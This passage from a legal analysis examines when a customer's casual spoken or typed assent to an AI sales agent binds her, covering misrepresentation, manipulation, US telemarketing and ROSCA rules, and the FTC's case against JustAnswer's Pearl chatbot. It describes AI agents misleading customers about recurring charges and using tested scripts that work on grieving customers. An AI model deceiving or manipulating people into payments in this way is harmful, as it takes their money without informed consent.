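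The Hamm ruling concerned unfair advertising, so it did not cancel any patient's contract, and the court allowed an appeal. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the case as not final in June. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar American decision at that time, but notes that a 2025 California law stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the CMA, the UK's competition and consumer regulator, similarly makes businesses responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another firm built the agent.

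In China, by contrast, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that a chatbot's promise did not bind its developer because AI cannot express legal intent (Li, 2026, *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*). A user named Liang had caught the chatbot giving the wrong location for a university campus, and it promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was mistaken. He then sued the developer. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* adds that, on the court's reasoning, AI cannot act as anyone's agent or representative.

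Liang wanted to enforce a wild promise made by a general information service that carried warnings about errors, while Dana wants to escape a contract that the company's own sales software negotiated. The company would find it awkward to argue that its agent's words don't express its own intent while relying on those same words as its offer to her.

Dana can therefore cancel for a material false statement even if nobody at the company intended it. Intent matters more if she claims damages for fraud, which generally requires that someone knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The company could say that no employee heard the call. She might answer with records showing that managers knew what the script led people to believe and kept using it.

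### When someone else did the deceiving

Now suppose a chatbot on an unrelated review site tells Dana the trial stops by itself, and she signs up on the photo company's own page. Under the Restatement she can still cancel, unless the photo company acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the deception, and either gave something of value or relied significantly on the deal. A month of storage might well count as something of value. Similar rules apply when an outsider uses threats or undue influence.

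The exception allocates the loss between two parties who did nothing wrong. Dana was deceived, but the company supplied what she ordered and could not have known why she ordered it. Her remaining claim is against the review site, which may be hard to find or unable to pay.

She has a better chance if the photo company pays the site for each sign-up. The company may control the site's wording, or complaints may have given it reason to know what the site was doing, though the payment does not automatically make the site its representative. Under English law, a party may also have to take precautions when the transaction itself looks suspicious. In *Barclays Bank v O'Brien* (1993), a husband misled his wife about how much of his company's debt their home would secure. The bank had not lied to her, but it knew that she was his wife and that the deal was not to her financial advantage. The House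 of Lords held that the bank should have taken steps to make sure she understood the risk.

If the deception makes the contract void, the company usually can't enforce it even if it acted in good faith, which is one reason courts treat contracts as void only in extreme cases. Whether a contract is void or voidable also affects resales. Someone who buys goods in good faith from a swindler can generally keep them if the swindler's contract with the victim was voidable and the victim had not yet cancelled it, but not if that contract was void. Refund schemes for fraud victims are separate from these rules.

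### Manipulation without a lie or a threat

*A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology* (Faraoni, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the University of York, argues that existing defences in English and Italian contract law can deal with AI that lies or coerces, but leave a gap when software manipulates a buyer while telling her only the truth. Such software finds out why a particular person buys things and adjusts its approach until she buys, in one example an e-cigarette. By the end, the buyer knows what she is getting and what it costs, and she wants it.

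Contract law ignores a buyer's motive, meaning her private reason for agreeing. Faraoni thinks this made sense in a marketplace, where a seller had to ask personal questions to learn a buyer's weaknesses, and the buyer could notice and walk away. Software can gather the same knowledge from years of data before the sale begins, without the buyer seeing it happen. So he argues that the law can no longer assume she had a chance to protect herself.

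His remedy would let courts examine everything that led to the agreement. Since nobody can easily prove what happened in a buyer's mind, he proposes two presumptions:

- If the buyer produces a privacy policy that mentions personalization and cognitive profiling, the court presumes that the company used manipulative technology on her.
- From that, the court presumes that her consent was defective.

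The company could rebut both by opening its systems and its record of the interaction to the court. If it failed to rebut them, the contract would be "para-void", a category Faraoni invented. Only the manipulated person could have the contract set aside, but the court would then treat it as if it had never existed, even if an innocent third party had since acquired rights under it. He prefers this to a voidable contract because a buyer who chooses to keep the deal may still be under the software's influence.

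Faraoni's *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques*, a journal article on English law, raises the same problem. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems, but it does not apply in England, and people will still sign contracts even where there is a ban. A separate contract remedy would also make a violation harder to treat as a business cost, because a company can budget for a fine more easily than for the chance that thousands of customers will cancel.

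The proposal is very broad. Many online shops personalize their offers and disclose this in a privacy policy, so the first presumption could cover ordinary product recommendations, depending on how strictly a court defined cognitive profiling. Defending a $15 sale could cost the company far more than the sale was worth. Customers who had changed their minds could threaten a claim to get out of a deal, and honest customers would probably pay higher prices to cover the risk. Third parties would suffer most, since they could lose what they had bought because of a conversation they knew nothing about.

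There is also limited evidence that profiling gives software the power Faraoni fears. In the book experiment described earlier, most people who kept the book they chose with the persuading chatbot still wanted it after learning about the promotion. A rule that automatically treated their consent as defective would override the wishes of many of them.

In *Contract Law and Persuasive Design*, Tjong Tjin Tai (2023) asks why the law permits sales influence at all. Contract law presumes free choice and intervenes mainly against intimidation and unequal information. It leaves presentation and sales skill alone unless they become abusive, but there is hardly any theory about where that limit lies. AI is hard to fit into this scheme because it resembles both a human assistant doing delegated work and a technical tool. He suggests that structural influences on choice may need stronger regulation,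 while traditional sales techniques do not.

On that view, the photo company's agent could praise the premium plan as warmly as any salesperson. The company would have more to justify if it tested thousands of scripts, kept the ones that worked best on grieving customers, and used them on everyone who fitted that profile. This distinction is attractive because a court could check the company's records for such testing, but it isn't sharp, since shops tested advertisements long before AI.

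The objection that a new defence would unsettle ordinary contracts is old. In *Reed v. King* (1983), also reprinted by Morris, a woman paid $76,000 for a house without knowing that a mother and four children had been murdered there. She said the murders had reduced its value to $65,000. The California court acknowledged the fear that disappointed buyers would use any upsetting fact to escape a bargain, but it let her claim proceed, stressing that the facts were unusual and that the seller allegedly knew they had measurably affected the price. A defence of manipulation could have similar limits. For example, it might require proof that the company deliberately used a personal vulnerability it knew about, or test results showing that it knew most buyers had misunderstood.

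### Rights to cancel without giving a reason

A withdrawal right avoids these arguments because the customer doesn't have to prove anything about the conversation. For most purchases made online or by phone, EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason. The period usually starts on delivery for goods, and when the contract is made for services. Consumers get up to 12 more months if the trader doesn't tell them about the right. Since June 2026, traders that sell through a website or app have also had to provide an online way to withdraw, such as a button.

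Protection in the United States is patchier. The federal cooling-off rule gives buyers three business days to cancel certain sales made at their homes or at temporary locations such as hotel rooms. It does not cover sales made entirely online or by phone, so it would not help Dana.

Even the European right can expire before someone like Dana discovers she needs it. Fourteen days after the call, she would still have more than two weeks of her free month left. In *Sofatutor* (2023), a case about an online tutoring service with a 30-day free trial, the EU's Court of Justice held that a consumer normally gets only one withdrawal period, at the start. If the trader did not say clearly and explicitly that the consumer would have to pay after the trial, a second withdrawal period starts when the paid period begins. Dana would have a good claim to a second period, because her agent mentioned the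 renewal only in passing and never gave the price.

Some purchases carry no right to withdraw, including hotel bookings for particular dates and goods made to order. Consumers can lose the right for digital content if they expressly agree to immediate access and acknowledge that they will lose it. An agent that obtained those statements as casually as it obtained "okay, sure" could talk people out of the right meant to let them undo a careless agreement. A customer who asks for a service to start at once may have to pay for the part she used before withdrawing.

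Customers also have to act to withdraw. Faraoni cites experimental evidence by Bogliacino and colleagues (2023) that a cooling-off period does little against manipulation, and he suspects that the same influence may affect a person's later decision to keep a purchase. People who misunderstood the terms don't know there is anything to cancel. Those who do try to withdraw may meet another of the company's agents, whose job is to persuade them to stay.

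## What do telephone-selling rules require of a spoken yes?

US telephone-selling rules require sellers to do more before they charge a customer, instead of leaving her to notice the charge and cancel later. The strictest requirements date from 2003, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) addressed human telemarketers who had people's card or bank details before they began their pitch. The FTC's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2003) calls these details preacquired account information. A seller might have them from an earlier purchase, as Dana's photo company does, or from another business such as a utility.

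### Charging people who had not read out a card number

On a sales call, people usually agreed to buy something by reading out their card number, and they could refuse by withholding it. But a seller who already had the number could submit a charge after any remark that sounded like agreement. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, surveyed 1,240 adults in June 2002 and found that only 30% knew telemarketers could charge their cards without getting the numbers from them. The rest might casually say "okay" to a free trial, believing the seller couldn't charge them yet.

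Cancellation records suggest that many people made this mistake. Minnesota's attorney general told the FTC that a bank subsidiary had processed 173,543 cancellations of club memberships and insurance policies in thirteen months, and that customers gave unauthorized billing as the reason for 55% of them. Some may have said so because it seemed the surest way to get a refund. The timing of cancellations is stronger evidence. At two financial institutions, the cancellation rate during the 30-day free trial was less than half the rate between days 31 and 90, and cancellations peaked at the first charge. The later period was twice as long, and a charge also reminds forgetful people to cancel, but if most customers had understood the offer, more of them would probably have cancelled while it was free.

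Few of these people complained to the authorities. When Illinois sued a company called Blitz Media, the state's attorney general had received 146 complaints about it. The state then found that the company had enrolled about 45,000 people in Illinois in its buyers' club, and that all but about 8,000 had cancelled or disputed the charge. Only about one in 300 people enrolled had complained to the attorney general, so a regulator who counted only complaints would have badly underestimated the problem.

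Sellers answered that stored details saved 35 to 60 seconds a call, prevented typing errors and kept card numbers away from call-centre staff who might steal them. They also cited a survey in which, they said, 85% of people found the billing method understandable. The FTC pointed out that this figure combined 52% who found it "mostly" understandable with 33% who found it "somewhat" understandable. Respondents also knew they were judging a script and not buying anything, so they had probably listened more carefully than a customer would.

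The FTC first proposed banning telemarketers from getting billing details from anyone except the customer. It dropped that plan, partly because some customers want sellers to keep their details. Someone who orders contact lenses by phone every three months may expect the shop to use the same card each time. A ban would also have missed sellers who got a card number from the customer and then charged it without permission. The final rule focuses on whether the customer agreed to the charge.

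### What the seller needs before charging

The current US federal rule, *Abusive telemarketing acts or practices* (16 CFR 310.4(a)(7)), requires the seller to get the customer's express informed consent to the charge and to the use of a particular account for every sale it covers. If the seller already has the account details, it must also identify the account clearly enough for the customer to know which one it will charge.

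The requirements are stricter when the seller already has the customer's account details and is offering a free trial that turns into a paid plan. The seller must get at least the last four digits of the account number from the customer, get her express agreement to a charge on that account, and record the entire transaction. The FTC set stricter rules for this combination because every state and federal case it knew of about telemarketing with stored account details had involved such a trial.

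"Express" means that the customer clearly says that she agrees. The FTC explained in 2003 that neither silence nor an ambiguous answer is enough. "Informed" means that the seller has already told her the required facts. For a free trial, these include the cost, that she will pay unless she cancels, the date of the charge, and how to cancel.

The FTC's compliance guide also explains what makes a spoken disclosure clear and conspicuous, a question that courts have hardly addressed in contract cases. The seller must speak at an understandable pace and in the same tone and volume as in the sales pitch. An agent that describes a free month warmly and then rushes through the renewal terms would fail this test.

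Dana placed the call herself, but the rule probably still covers the offer. The guide defines an upsell as an attempt to sell something extra during a call, and the rule applies to upsells even when the customer called for another reason. The rule also applies whatever technology the seller uses, so the company can't avoid it by replacing its staff with an AI agent.

| Requirement | What it helps to prove | What happened on Dana's call |
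|---|---|---|
| State the cost, the charge date and how to cancel | She had the facts she needed to decide | The agent mentioned renewal at "the standard rate" after the trial, but not the price or how to cancel |
| Get express agreement to the charge | Her yes was about paying | "Okay, sure" answered a question about going ahead with premium |
| Identify the account and get agreement to use it | She knew where the money would come from | The agent mentioned "the card we have" and did not ask whether it could use it |
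| Obtain at least the last four digits from her | She turned her attention to payment | The agent never asked for them |
| Record the whole transaction | What both sides said, and in what order | The company has a recording of her yes, which is not enough by itself |

Failing to get the last four digits of Dana's card would be enough to put the company in breach of the rules, even if a judge decided that she had made a contract. The agent also had to say promptly that it was selling something, but "I'll put you on premium so it doesn't happen again" sounds like part of the repair. To comply, it could have told her that premium would cost $15 a month from a stated date, explained how to cancel, and asked her to read out the four digits if she agreed to pay with that card.

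In February 2003 the FTC sued Preferred Alliance over sales much like this one. According to the complaint, telemarketers sold people vitamins or diet aids and then offered them a "trial gift" at no charge. They did not mention that Preferred Alliance would charge each customer's card $99.95 a year unless she cancelled. The customer had just read out her card number, but for the vitamins or diet aids. The company later mailed a membership kit and a notice of automatic billing, but many people threw them away as junk mail. These are allegations, not findings by a court.

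### What four digits can prove

The best evidence for the digit requirement comes from a telemarketing firm whose lawyer wrote to the FTC in October 2002. The firm used stored account details, and its clients were getting too many returns. It tried changing its disclosures and having its staff read at least four digits of the account number to the customer. Neither change kept sales competitive while ensuring that buyers knew what they were agreeing to.

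Then the firm asked customers to read out part of the number themselves. Complaints from people who said they hadn't meant to buy fell, and sales fell by about 25% compared with calls on which staff read the digits. Some of the lost buyers had presumably not meant to buy, while others may have wanted the product but been unwilling to fetch a card. The letter does not separate the two groups. This was one firm's account of its own business, not a controlled experiment, though the firm had little reason to exaggerate how much a safeguard reduced its sales.

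The recording contains the same four digits whether the seller or the customer says them. If the seller reads them, the customer can respond with the same "mm-hm" she has been giving throughout the call. Having to supply them herself makes her stop and do something that people associate with paying.

This association may be weaker now. Companies often ask for the last four digits of a card to check a caller's identity, and some people know theirs by heart. If the photo company's agent had asked for them at the start to find Dana's account, she would have supplied them without thinking about a purchase. The FTC anticipated this in 2003 and said that digits given for identification, or to prove eligibility for a prize, do not show consent to a charge. The agent would have to ask for the digits again and make the reason clear.

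The FTC thought it would be even better if sellers could not charge a customer until she gave them her account number. A careless yes would then not be enough for a charge, whatever the agent said. But this would be inconvenient for customers like the contact-lens buyer, and a seller could still lie about what the number was for.

### Permission to call is separate from permission to charge

A person can agree to receive calls from a company without agreeing to buy anything. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), the main federal law on automated calls, is administered by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). With some exceptions, it prohibits calls to mobile phones that use an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the person called has given prior express consent. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial, as MS Law Group's *FCC Makes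 It Official* reported. A company therefore needs customers' permission before its AI agent calls them, even though the agent generates its speech during the call.

The FCC also adopted a rule that would have limited each consent to one seller, according to Advertising Law Updates' *FCC Rule Imposes New 'One-to-One' Consent Requirements for Robocalls, Robotexts*. Without that limit, someone who fills in a form on a comparison website may be agreeing to calls from a long list of companies. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down in January 2025, before it took effect. The FCC then restored the earlier wording, effective 30 April 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *FCC's 'Delete Delete Delete' Blitz Against Pesky Texts*.

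In *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control of TX* (2026), the ruling mentioned earlier, the Fifth Circuit accepted spoken consent to automated sales calls despite an FCC regulation requiring it in writing. Radley Bradford had put his mobile number on a pest-control agreement in case the company needed to contact him. The company then made prerecorded calls to schedule inspections before his plan came up for renewal. He renewed four times and later sued.

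The court decided that Bradford expressly consented to those calls by giving his number, noting that he had set no limit on their purpose and had never objected to them. This is hard to reconcile with the court's own definition of express consent, which leaves nothing to inference, because treating a number given for contact as consent to recorded calls about renewal seems to require an inference. Bradford made this argument too late, and the court also rejected it.

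*Bradford* binds federal trial courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A federal trial court in Maryland followed the same reasoning on 20 March 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *Dialing Back FCC's Rule on Written Consent Requirement for Telemarketing Robocalls*. The FTC separately requires a signed agreement for prerecorded sales calls, and neither decision removed that requirement. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the seller must clearly explain before the agreement is signed that it authorizes such calls, and can't make signing a condition of a purchase. The FTC's term "prerecorded" applies less clearly to AI agents than the TCPA's "artificial", because a company could argue that an AI agent's live conversation is not prerecorded.

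If the photo company had called Dana in Texas, the number on her account might have been enough to permit the call under the TCPA, but it would not have shown that she agreed to pay $15 a month. She could find it easier to sue over an unlawful call than over the charge. The TCPA lets people claim $500 for each unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. The law behind the Telemarketing Sales Rule allows private lawsuits only by people with more than $50,000 in actual damages, so customers like Dana depend on the FTC or a state to enforce the rule. The civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's guide.

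### Does the agent have to say that it is AI?

The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (August 2024) proposed a definition of an AI-generated call and two disclosures, one when a person consents to receive such calls and another during the call.

Consumer groups wanted the disclosures only for some calls. Saunders and Carter (2024), in *Reply Comments in Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers*, argued that an appointment reminder is much the same whether a recorded person or a synthetic voice reads it. They saw more danger in calls that imitate a particular person or organisation, and in calls in which an AI asks and answers questions. In one example, a debt collector's AI questions someone about their ability to pay and then presses for immediate payment, while the person believes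 they are talking to a human.

The duty to disclose AI appears to still be a proposal. The FCC prepared a draft order for its meeting on 30 September 2026, but the summary in the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026) covers how people withdraw consent to automated calls and includes no duty to disclose AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* describes a bill in Congress that would require disclosure on automated calls that use AI to imitate a human.

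The Club for Growth, a conservative political group, asked the FCC to let political organisations use artificial voices in unsolicited calls to mobile phones before the November 2026 elections (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). In October an FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order on the request (EconoTimes, 2026, *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes*).

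A disclosure rule might make Dana more careful by telling her whether she was talking to a person or an AI, but it would not tell her the price of the plan or when the free month ended.

### Calls and chats outside the rule

The Telemarketing Sales Rule exempts many calls that customers make. The sale would generally have been exempt if Dana had called the photo company on her own initiative to ask for premium, or if she had called in response to a television or online advertisement for the plan. The reasoning is that such a customer already wants to buy and has not been interrupted by a seller. But Dana could still misunderstand the renewal terms, and the company would still have her stored card.

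Whether an offer counts as an upsell can depend on how prominently the product was advertised. In an example from the FTC's guide, a customer calls about a home gym she saw in an infomercial, and the seller also offers a free trial of a cookbook series. The cookbook offer is an upsell if the infomercial mentioned the books only in passing, but it is exempt if they were as prominent as the gym. An agent that can offer hundreds of products would need information about what each caller had seen to determine which rules applied.

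The rule also leaves out banks, non-profit organisations and common carriers such as telephone companies when they do their own selling, but it covers outside companies that sell for them. Most calls between businesses are exempt, and a sales campaign is covered only if it involves more than one call across state lines.

Typed chat is a bigger gap for AI agents, because the rule covers selling by telephone. If Dana had typed "okay, sure" on the company's website, the rule would not have required the four digits or a full recording. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act has its own consent requirement for online sales, but it doesn't require either step. A "talk to us" button inside an app is harder to classify. Dana would hear the same voice and could say the same words, but the company might argue that she never made a telephone call.

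The rules on permission to contact people may also cover text messages. The FCC treats texts as calls under the TCPA, but some federal trial courts have recently disagreed, according to CompliancePoint's *Courts Continue to Dismantle the FCC's TCPA Playbook*.

### A second person or a written reply

The seller collects the evidence in both cases, whether it is the four digits or the recording. US rules against "slamming", which means switching a customer to another telephone company without permission, offer an alternative. Under the FCC's rules as of 2024, a telephone company could prove permission in several ways, including a signed letter or confirmation by an independent verifier.

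The verifier could not belong to the carrier, earn more by confirming the switch, or work in the same place as the carrier's sales staff. The salesperson had to leave the call once the verifier joined. The verifier then checked who the customer was, whether she had authority over the account and whether she wanted to change carriers. The customer also had to confirm that she understood she was changing carriers, not upgrading her existing service. The verifier recorded this part of the call.

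For Dana, a similar verifier might ask, "Do you understand that this is a new monthly charge and not part of the repair?" That question addresses her most likely mistake. A verifier who gains nothing from the sale also has less reason to rush. A second AI system could do the job cheaply, but it would hardly be independent if the photo company wrote its instructions and rewarded it for completed sales.

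Independent verification comes after the sales pitch, so a salesperson can tell the customer that the verifier's questions are a formality and that she should say yes to all of them. In 2018 the FCC decided that a material misrepresentation during the sales call invalidates the customer's permission, even if she later answers all the verifier's questions correctly.

Some EU countries have used the option to make telephone agreements binding only once the customer accepts them in writing. In Italy, a consumer is bound to a contract made by telephone only after signing the offer or accepting it in writing. France has a similar rule for calls made by the business. Dana rang the photo company, so she would have a stronger argument in Italy than in France.

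The UK's 2013 consumer contract regulations do not require a signature before a telephone agreement becomes binding. The trader must confirm the contract in a lasting form, such as an email, and must do so before a service begins. Dana could be bound as soon as she said yes, though she would normally have 14 days to cancel.

The difference matters most to people who don't read their messages. If Dana ignores the company's email, she owes nothing under the Italian rule, but under the British rule the contract stands and she may miss her chance to cancel. The FTC had seen this problem with notices that American telemarketers sent by post. In 2003 it barred sellers from using written confirmation after the call as authorization for a free trial that turned into a paid plan.

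Waiting for a reply also has drawbacks. Some people who want the product will forget to answer, and a customer whose uploads have stopped may need more storage right away. The company could give her the free month immediately and start the paid plan only if she accepted it in writing.

### What a recording cannot show

The FTC required a recording of the whole transaction because sellers had been recording only the part most favourable to them. Their "verification" tapes often began at the end of a long pitch, after the salesperson had said the recording was meant to prevent clerical errors. One script told customers that they didn't have to decide over the phone because the company was sending information by post. The taped section then mentioned the charge, but anyone who heard only the tape would not know that the customer had just been told she didn't have to decide.

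A recording of only the last exchange of Dana's call would mislead in the same way. The full recording would include her question about paying and show how quickly the agent read the renewal terms.

Even a complete recording is only evidence that Dana assented, and it does not establish what she had decided. Having to give four digits would make her mistake less likely, but she might still think the company needs a card to set up a free account.

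The recording also can't show why the agent chose its words. Listeners to Dana's call would hear a remark about her mother's pictures, but they wouldn't learn that the software had found those pictures in her account or that similar remarks had worked well on other customers. An investigator would need the agent's instructions, the customer data it used and the results of any script tests to find that out. The company controls those records as well as the recording.

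A voice also does not prove who is speaking or whether they may use the account. A teenager can read four digits from a parent's card, and software can now imitate a customer's voice. The company would need some other check to establish that the card's owner had agreed.

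## How does the law on dark patterns treat consent obtained by a chatbot?

If Dana had typed "okay, sure" into a chat window on the photo company's website, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA) would be the main federal law covering her subscription. ROSCA covers online sales with a negative option, an offer in which the seller treats silence or a failure to cancel as agreement to be charged. Dana's free month is a negative option because the company starts charging her unless she cancels.

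Congress passed ROSCA after a Senate committee investigated three companies that enrolled online shoppers in membership clubs. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) describes how shops passed their customers' card numbers to the clubs, so people could join without entering their card details. The practice brought in more than $1 billion, and customers asked their banks to reverse charges 1.4 million times between 2006 and 2008.

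ROSCA banned these transfers. An outside seller that makes an offer just after an online purchase must now get the full card number from the customer and have them take a further step, such as ticking a box. A company that sells its own subscription does not have to do this, even if it already has the customer's card details.

### What ROSCA requires

Any company that sells online with a negative option has three duties:

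- Before it obtains the customer's billing information, it must provide text that clearly and conspicuously discloses all the material terms.
- Before it charges the customer, it must obtain her express informed consent.
- It must give her a simple way to stop recurring charges.

If Dana's call had been a typed chat, the photo company would have failed the first duty, because the agent never mentioned the $15 charge. The company would then struggle to show that she gave informed consent, since she did not know the amount. Emailing her the price on day two would be too late to meet the disclosure duty, though it might still help her cancel.

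The word "text" is hard to apply to a voice agent. If Dana had spoken to the agent inside the company's app, a court might treat the subscription as an internet sale, and the company would then have to show her the terms in writing. If she had spoken to it on an ordinary telephone call, she would have to rely on the telephone-selling rules.

ROSCA does not define "express informed consent". In a 2021 policy statement, the FTC advised companies to get customers' agreement to the recurring charge separately from the rest of the sale, and to leave out anything that distracts from that agreement. Courts don't have to follow that advice. Customers can't sue under ROSCA, so they depend on the FTC or a state attorney general to enforce it.

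### Pearl's five-dollar offer

The FTC applied ROSCA to a chatbot's sales message when it sued JustAnswer and its chief executive, Andrew Kurtzig, on 13 January 2026. JustAnswer's $5 trial had led to the *Sellers* decision. An unredacted version of the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), filed on 20 April, quotes the company's internal messages and describes its tests. The details below are the FTC's allegations, and JustAnswer disputes that it broke the law.

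By spring 2023, 99% of JustAnswer's customers arrived through search advertisements. Someone looking for an online vet would click an advertisement that gave no price and reach a page that introduced a chatbot called Pearl as the vet's assistant. Customers had to use Pearl to reach an expert. After asking about the animal, Pearl offered a form to "join JustAnswer for $5 (fully-refundable)" and said it would brief the vet while the customer filled it in.

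The form asked for an email address and card details. Small print between those boxes and a large "Confirm now" button stated that the customer agreed to pay a one-time joining fee and a monthly membership fee, both due that day. The monthly fee was $39 in one version and has ranged from $28 to $125. Someone who expected to pay $5 for an answer could pay $44 immediately and another $39 every month until they cancelled.

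On a computer, Pearl's message stayed on the screen beside the form. In July 2022 a customer-service supervisor went through the process as a customer would and reported that people could miss the monthly charge because they assumed they already knew the total cost. A chat message can thus weaken a disclosure that follows it, because customers who think they have been told the price have little reason to look for another one in the small print.

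JustAnswer had sometimes stated the monthly price more prominently. A form from October 2022 showed it in a line above the boxes for card details. Around mid-2024, the company removed that line from most of its forms and left the price only in the small print. It also removed the price from the pages where most customers first encountered Pearl, although few people would have seen it there because it was halfway down the page and fewer than half of those who signed up scrolled at all.

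Complaints stayed high even while the price was in larger print. The FTC takes this as evidence that Pearl's promise was still misleading people. JustAnswer could respond that some customers will say they were unaware of a charge no matter how clearly a company states it.

### The test of "plus a monthly plan"

In 2021 JustAnswer tested two versions of Pearl's last message. One invited people to join "for only $1 plus a monthly plan", and the other left out "plus a monthly plan". The version that mentioned the plan led to significantly fewer sign-ups.

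The fall in sign-ups does not by itself show how many people the shorter message misled. Some may have understood the membership either way and left sooner when Pearl mentioned it. Others may have disliked the phrase "a monthly plan", which gave no price and could have suggested something worse than the real terms.

JustAnswer also interviewed customers about the two versions, which helps to distinguish between these explanations. Most of those who saw the longer message understood that they would be joining a membership immediately. Fewer of those who saw the shorter one did. The researchers suggested that the company explain the joining fee better and make sure customers knew they would pay both fees at once. Some people evidently misunderstood even the longer version, and interviewees probably read more carefully than a customer seeking help for a sick dog would.

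Executives, including Kurtzig, received both sets of results. According to the FTC, they chose the shorter message because the longer one reduced sign-ups. In the earlier model of a vague script, a company could choose misleading wording because it measured only sales. If the FTC's account is right, JustAnswer also measured understanding and still chose the version that sold more.

### Complaints, refunds and disputed charges

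Between February 2020 and July 2024, JustAnswer's staff tagged 679,035 complaints, or about 416 a day, as coming from customers who were unaware of the recurring membership. By comparison, Rijo reports that in 2024 the FTC received nearly 70 complaints a day about negative options and recurring subscriptions at all companies.

The tag covered complaints from people who said they did not know about the continuing charges or thought they were paying once for one question. It left out complaints tagged only as "unsure about the costs of membership", some of which came from customers who had expected to pay $5 or less. But one person may have complained more than once, and some may have claimed ignorance to get a refund. The figure is strong evidence that confusion was widespread, but it is not a count of people who consented without meaning to.

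Disputed charges give a rough estimate of how many customers signed up by mistake. In 2022 about 238,000 customers, more than 8% of JustAnswer's active users, disputed a charge with their card company, and more than 115,000 of them called it fraudulent. The true rate of mistaken sign-ups could be lower than 8%, because some of these customers may have forgotten what they had bought or failed to recognize the company's name. It could also be higher, because other confused customers probably never contacted their card company.

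That year JustAnswer refunded $7.9 million to more than 90,000 customers whose requests it classed as "Payment Confusion". Its agents declined half of the requests in that category. The FTC alleges that the company generally refused refunds to people who said they had not known about the subscription, unless they threatened legal action, a card dispute or a bad review.

Refunds also reduced JustAnswer's chargebacks, which are payments that a bank reverses after a customer disputes them. Visa and Mastercard monitor sellers with many chargebacks and can fine them or close their accounts. JustAnswer used a service that refunds disputed payments before they become chargebacks, and in 2022 this prevented 76% of the chargebacks it would otherwise have had. According to an internal presentation, the service kept the company out of the monitoring programmes. Customers who went to their card company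 got their money back, but their refunds also removed a warning sign that might have protected other customers.

### A misleading line, with little tailored persuasion

Pearl gathered details about each customer's problem, but the line at the centre of the case was nearly the same for everyone. The FTC does not allege that Pearl worked out what would persuade a particular customer. JustAnswer did test headings that matched the customer's question, such as "Fix your laptop's power issue now". Such a heading may catch a worried person's attention, but it contains no false claim about the price.

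Michigan Public (2026) describes a service in which a language model generates answers and a human handles follow-up questions and fact checking. This technology matters less to the lawsuit than the wording of the offer, because a person or an ordinary web page could have made the same $5 promise and created the same problem.

Fixed wording also makes the FTC's case easier to prove. If an agent improvised the offer, the FTC would need a large sample of conversations instead of a few screenshots. A company might then defend itself by pointing to customers who had received a clear explanation of the monthly charge from the agent.

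### JustAnswer's defence and three related cases

JustAnswer says it "met or exceeded all legal disclosure requirements" (PPC Land, 2026), and it has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit. According to MLex's *JustAnswer moves to dismiss US FTC's ROSCA complaint over misleading subscription signups* (2026), the company argues that the price, renewal and timing of the charges appear directly beside the "Confirm now" button, and that customers who complete the purchase therefore give express informed consent. It accuses the FTC of adding formatting requirements that are not in ROSCA.

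This defence has some merit. The small print tells people what clicking "Confirm now" will do, which is the kind of explanation the Ninth Circuit looks for in contract cases. In *Quamina*, similar wording was enough to send a customer's claims to arbitration. But an arbitration case can depend on whether a reasonable person would have noticed a link to the terms, whereas the FTC is asking whether people understood what they would pay. Pearl's message gave them a much lower figure just before they reached the form.

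The FTC claims that JustAnswer misrepresented the cost, failed to disclose the material terms clearly and failed to obtain express informed consent. It does not claim that the company made cancellation too difficult. The FTC wants a court order against these practices, money back for customers and civil penalties.

JustAnswer and Kurtzig filed motions to dismiss on 16 March. The FTC opposed the motions on 27 April, and the defendants replied on 11 May. The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026), dated 30 June, lists no decision on them. Even if the court denies the motions, the FTC will still have to prove its allegations.

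Three other cases help to show how a court might read ROSCA.

- **Uber.** On 10 April 2026, a judge in the same federal district allowed nearly all of the FTC's case over the Uber One subscription to continue. Mondaq reports that the judge considered the allegations about unclear disclosures plausible and would not resolve them at such an early stage. JustAnswer's argument about the position of its small print may likewise need evidence about what customers noticed, though another judge has its case and does not have to follow the Uber ruling.
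- **Doxo.** In a case about an online bill-payment service, a judge in Washington state refused in March 2025 to dismiss the FTC's ROSCA claim. The ruling, described by GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, links the first two duties. If a company has not disclosed a material term, its customers cannot give express informed consent to it. Doxo later settled for $2.1 million after the judge had granted partial summary judgment, according to Law360's *Doxo To Pay FTC $2.1M Over Misleading Ads And Fees*.
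- **Amazon.** In September 2025, shortly before Amazon agreed to its $2.5 billion settlement over Prime, a judge in Seattle ruled that it had broken ROSCA by collecting billing information before disclosing Prime's terms. The order of events can therefore decide a case even if the customer sees every term before the charge. A chat agent should not ask for a card to pay a $5 fee and then explain the membership.

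The timing rule is harder to apply to Dana because the photo company already had her card details from an earlier purchase. ROSCA does not specify whether "before obtaining" billing information means before that purchase or before the company uses the details for the new one. The first reading would make it impossible to sell a new subscription using a stored card, so a court would probably prefer the second. The company would still need Dana's express informed consent to the new charge.

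### The subscription rule that never took effect

The FTC tried to replace this patchwork with one rule for all subscriptions. Its original 1973 Negative Option Rule covers only plans under which a seller announces each shipment of goods and sends it unless the customer declines, as book clubs used to do. It does not cover free trials that turn into paid plans.

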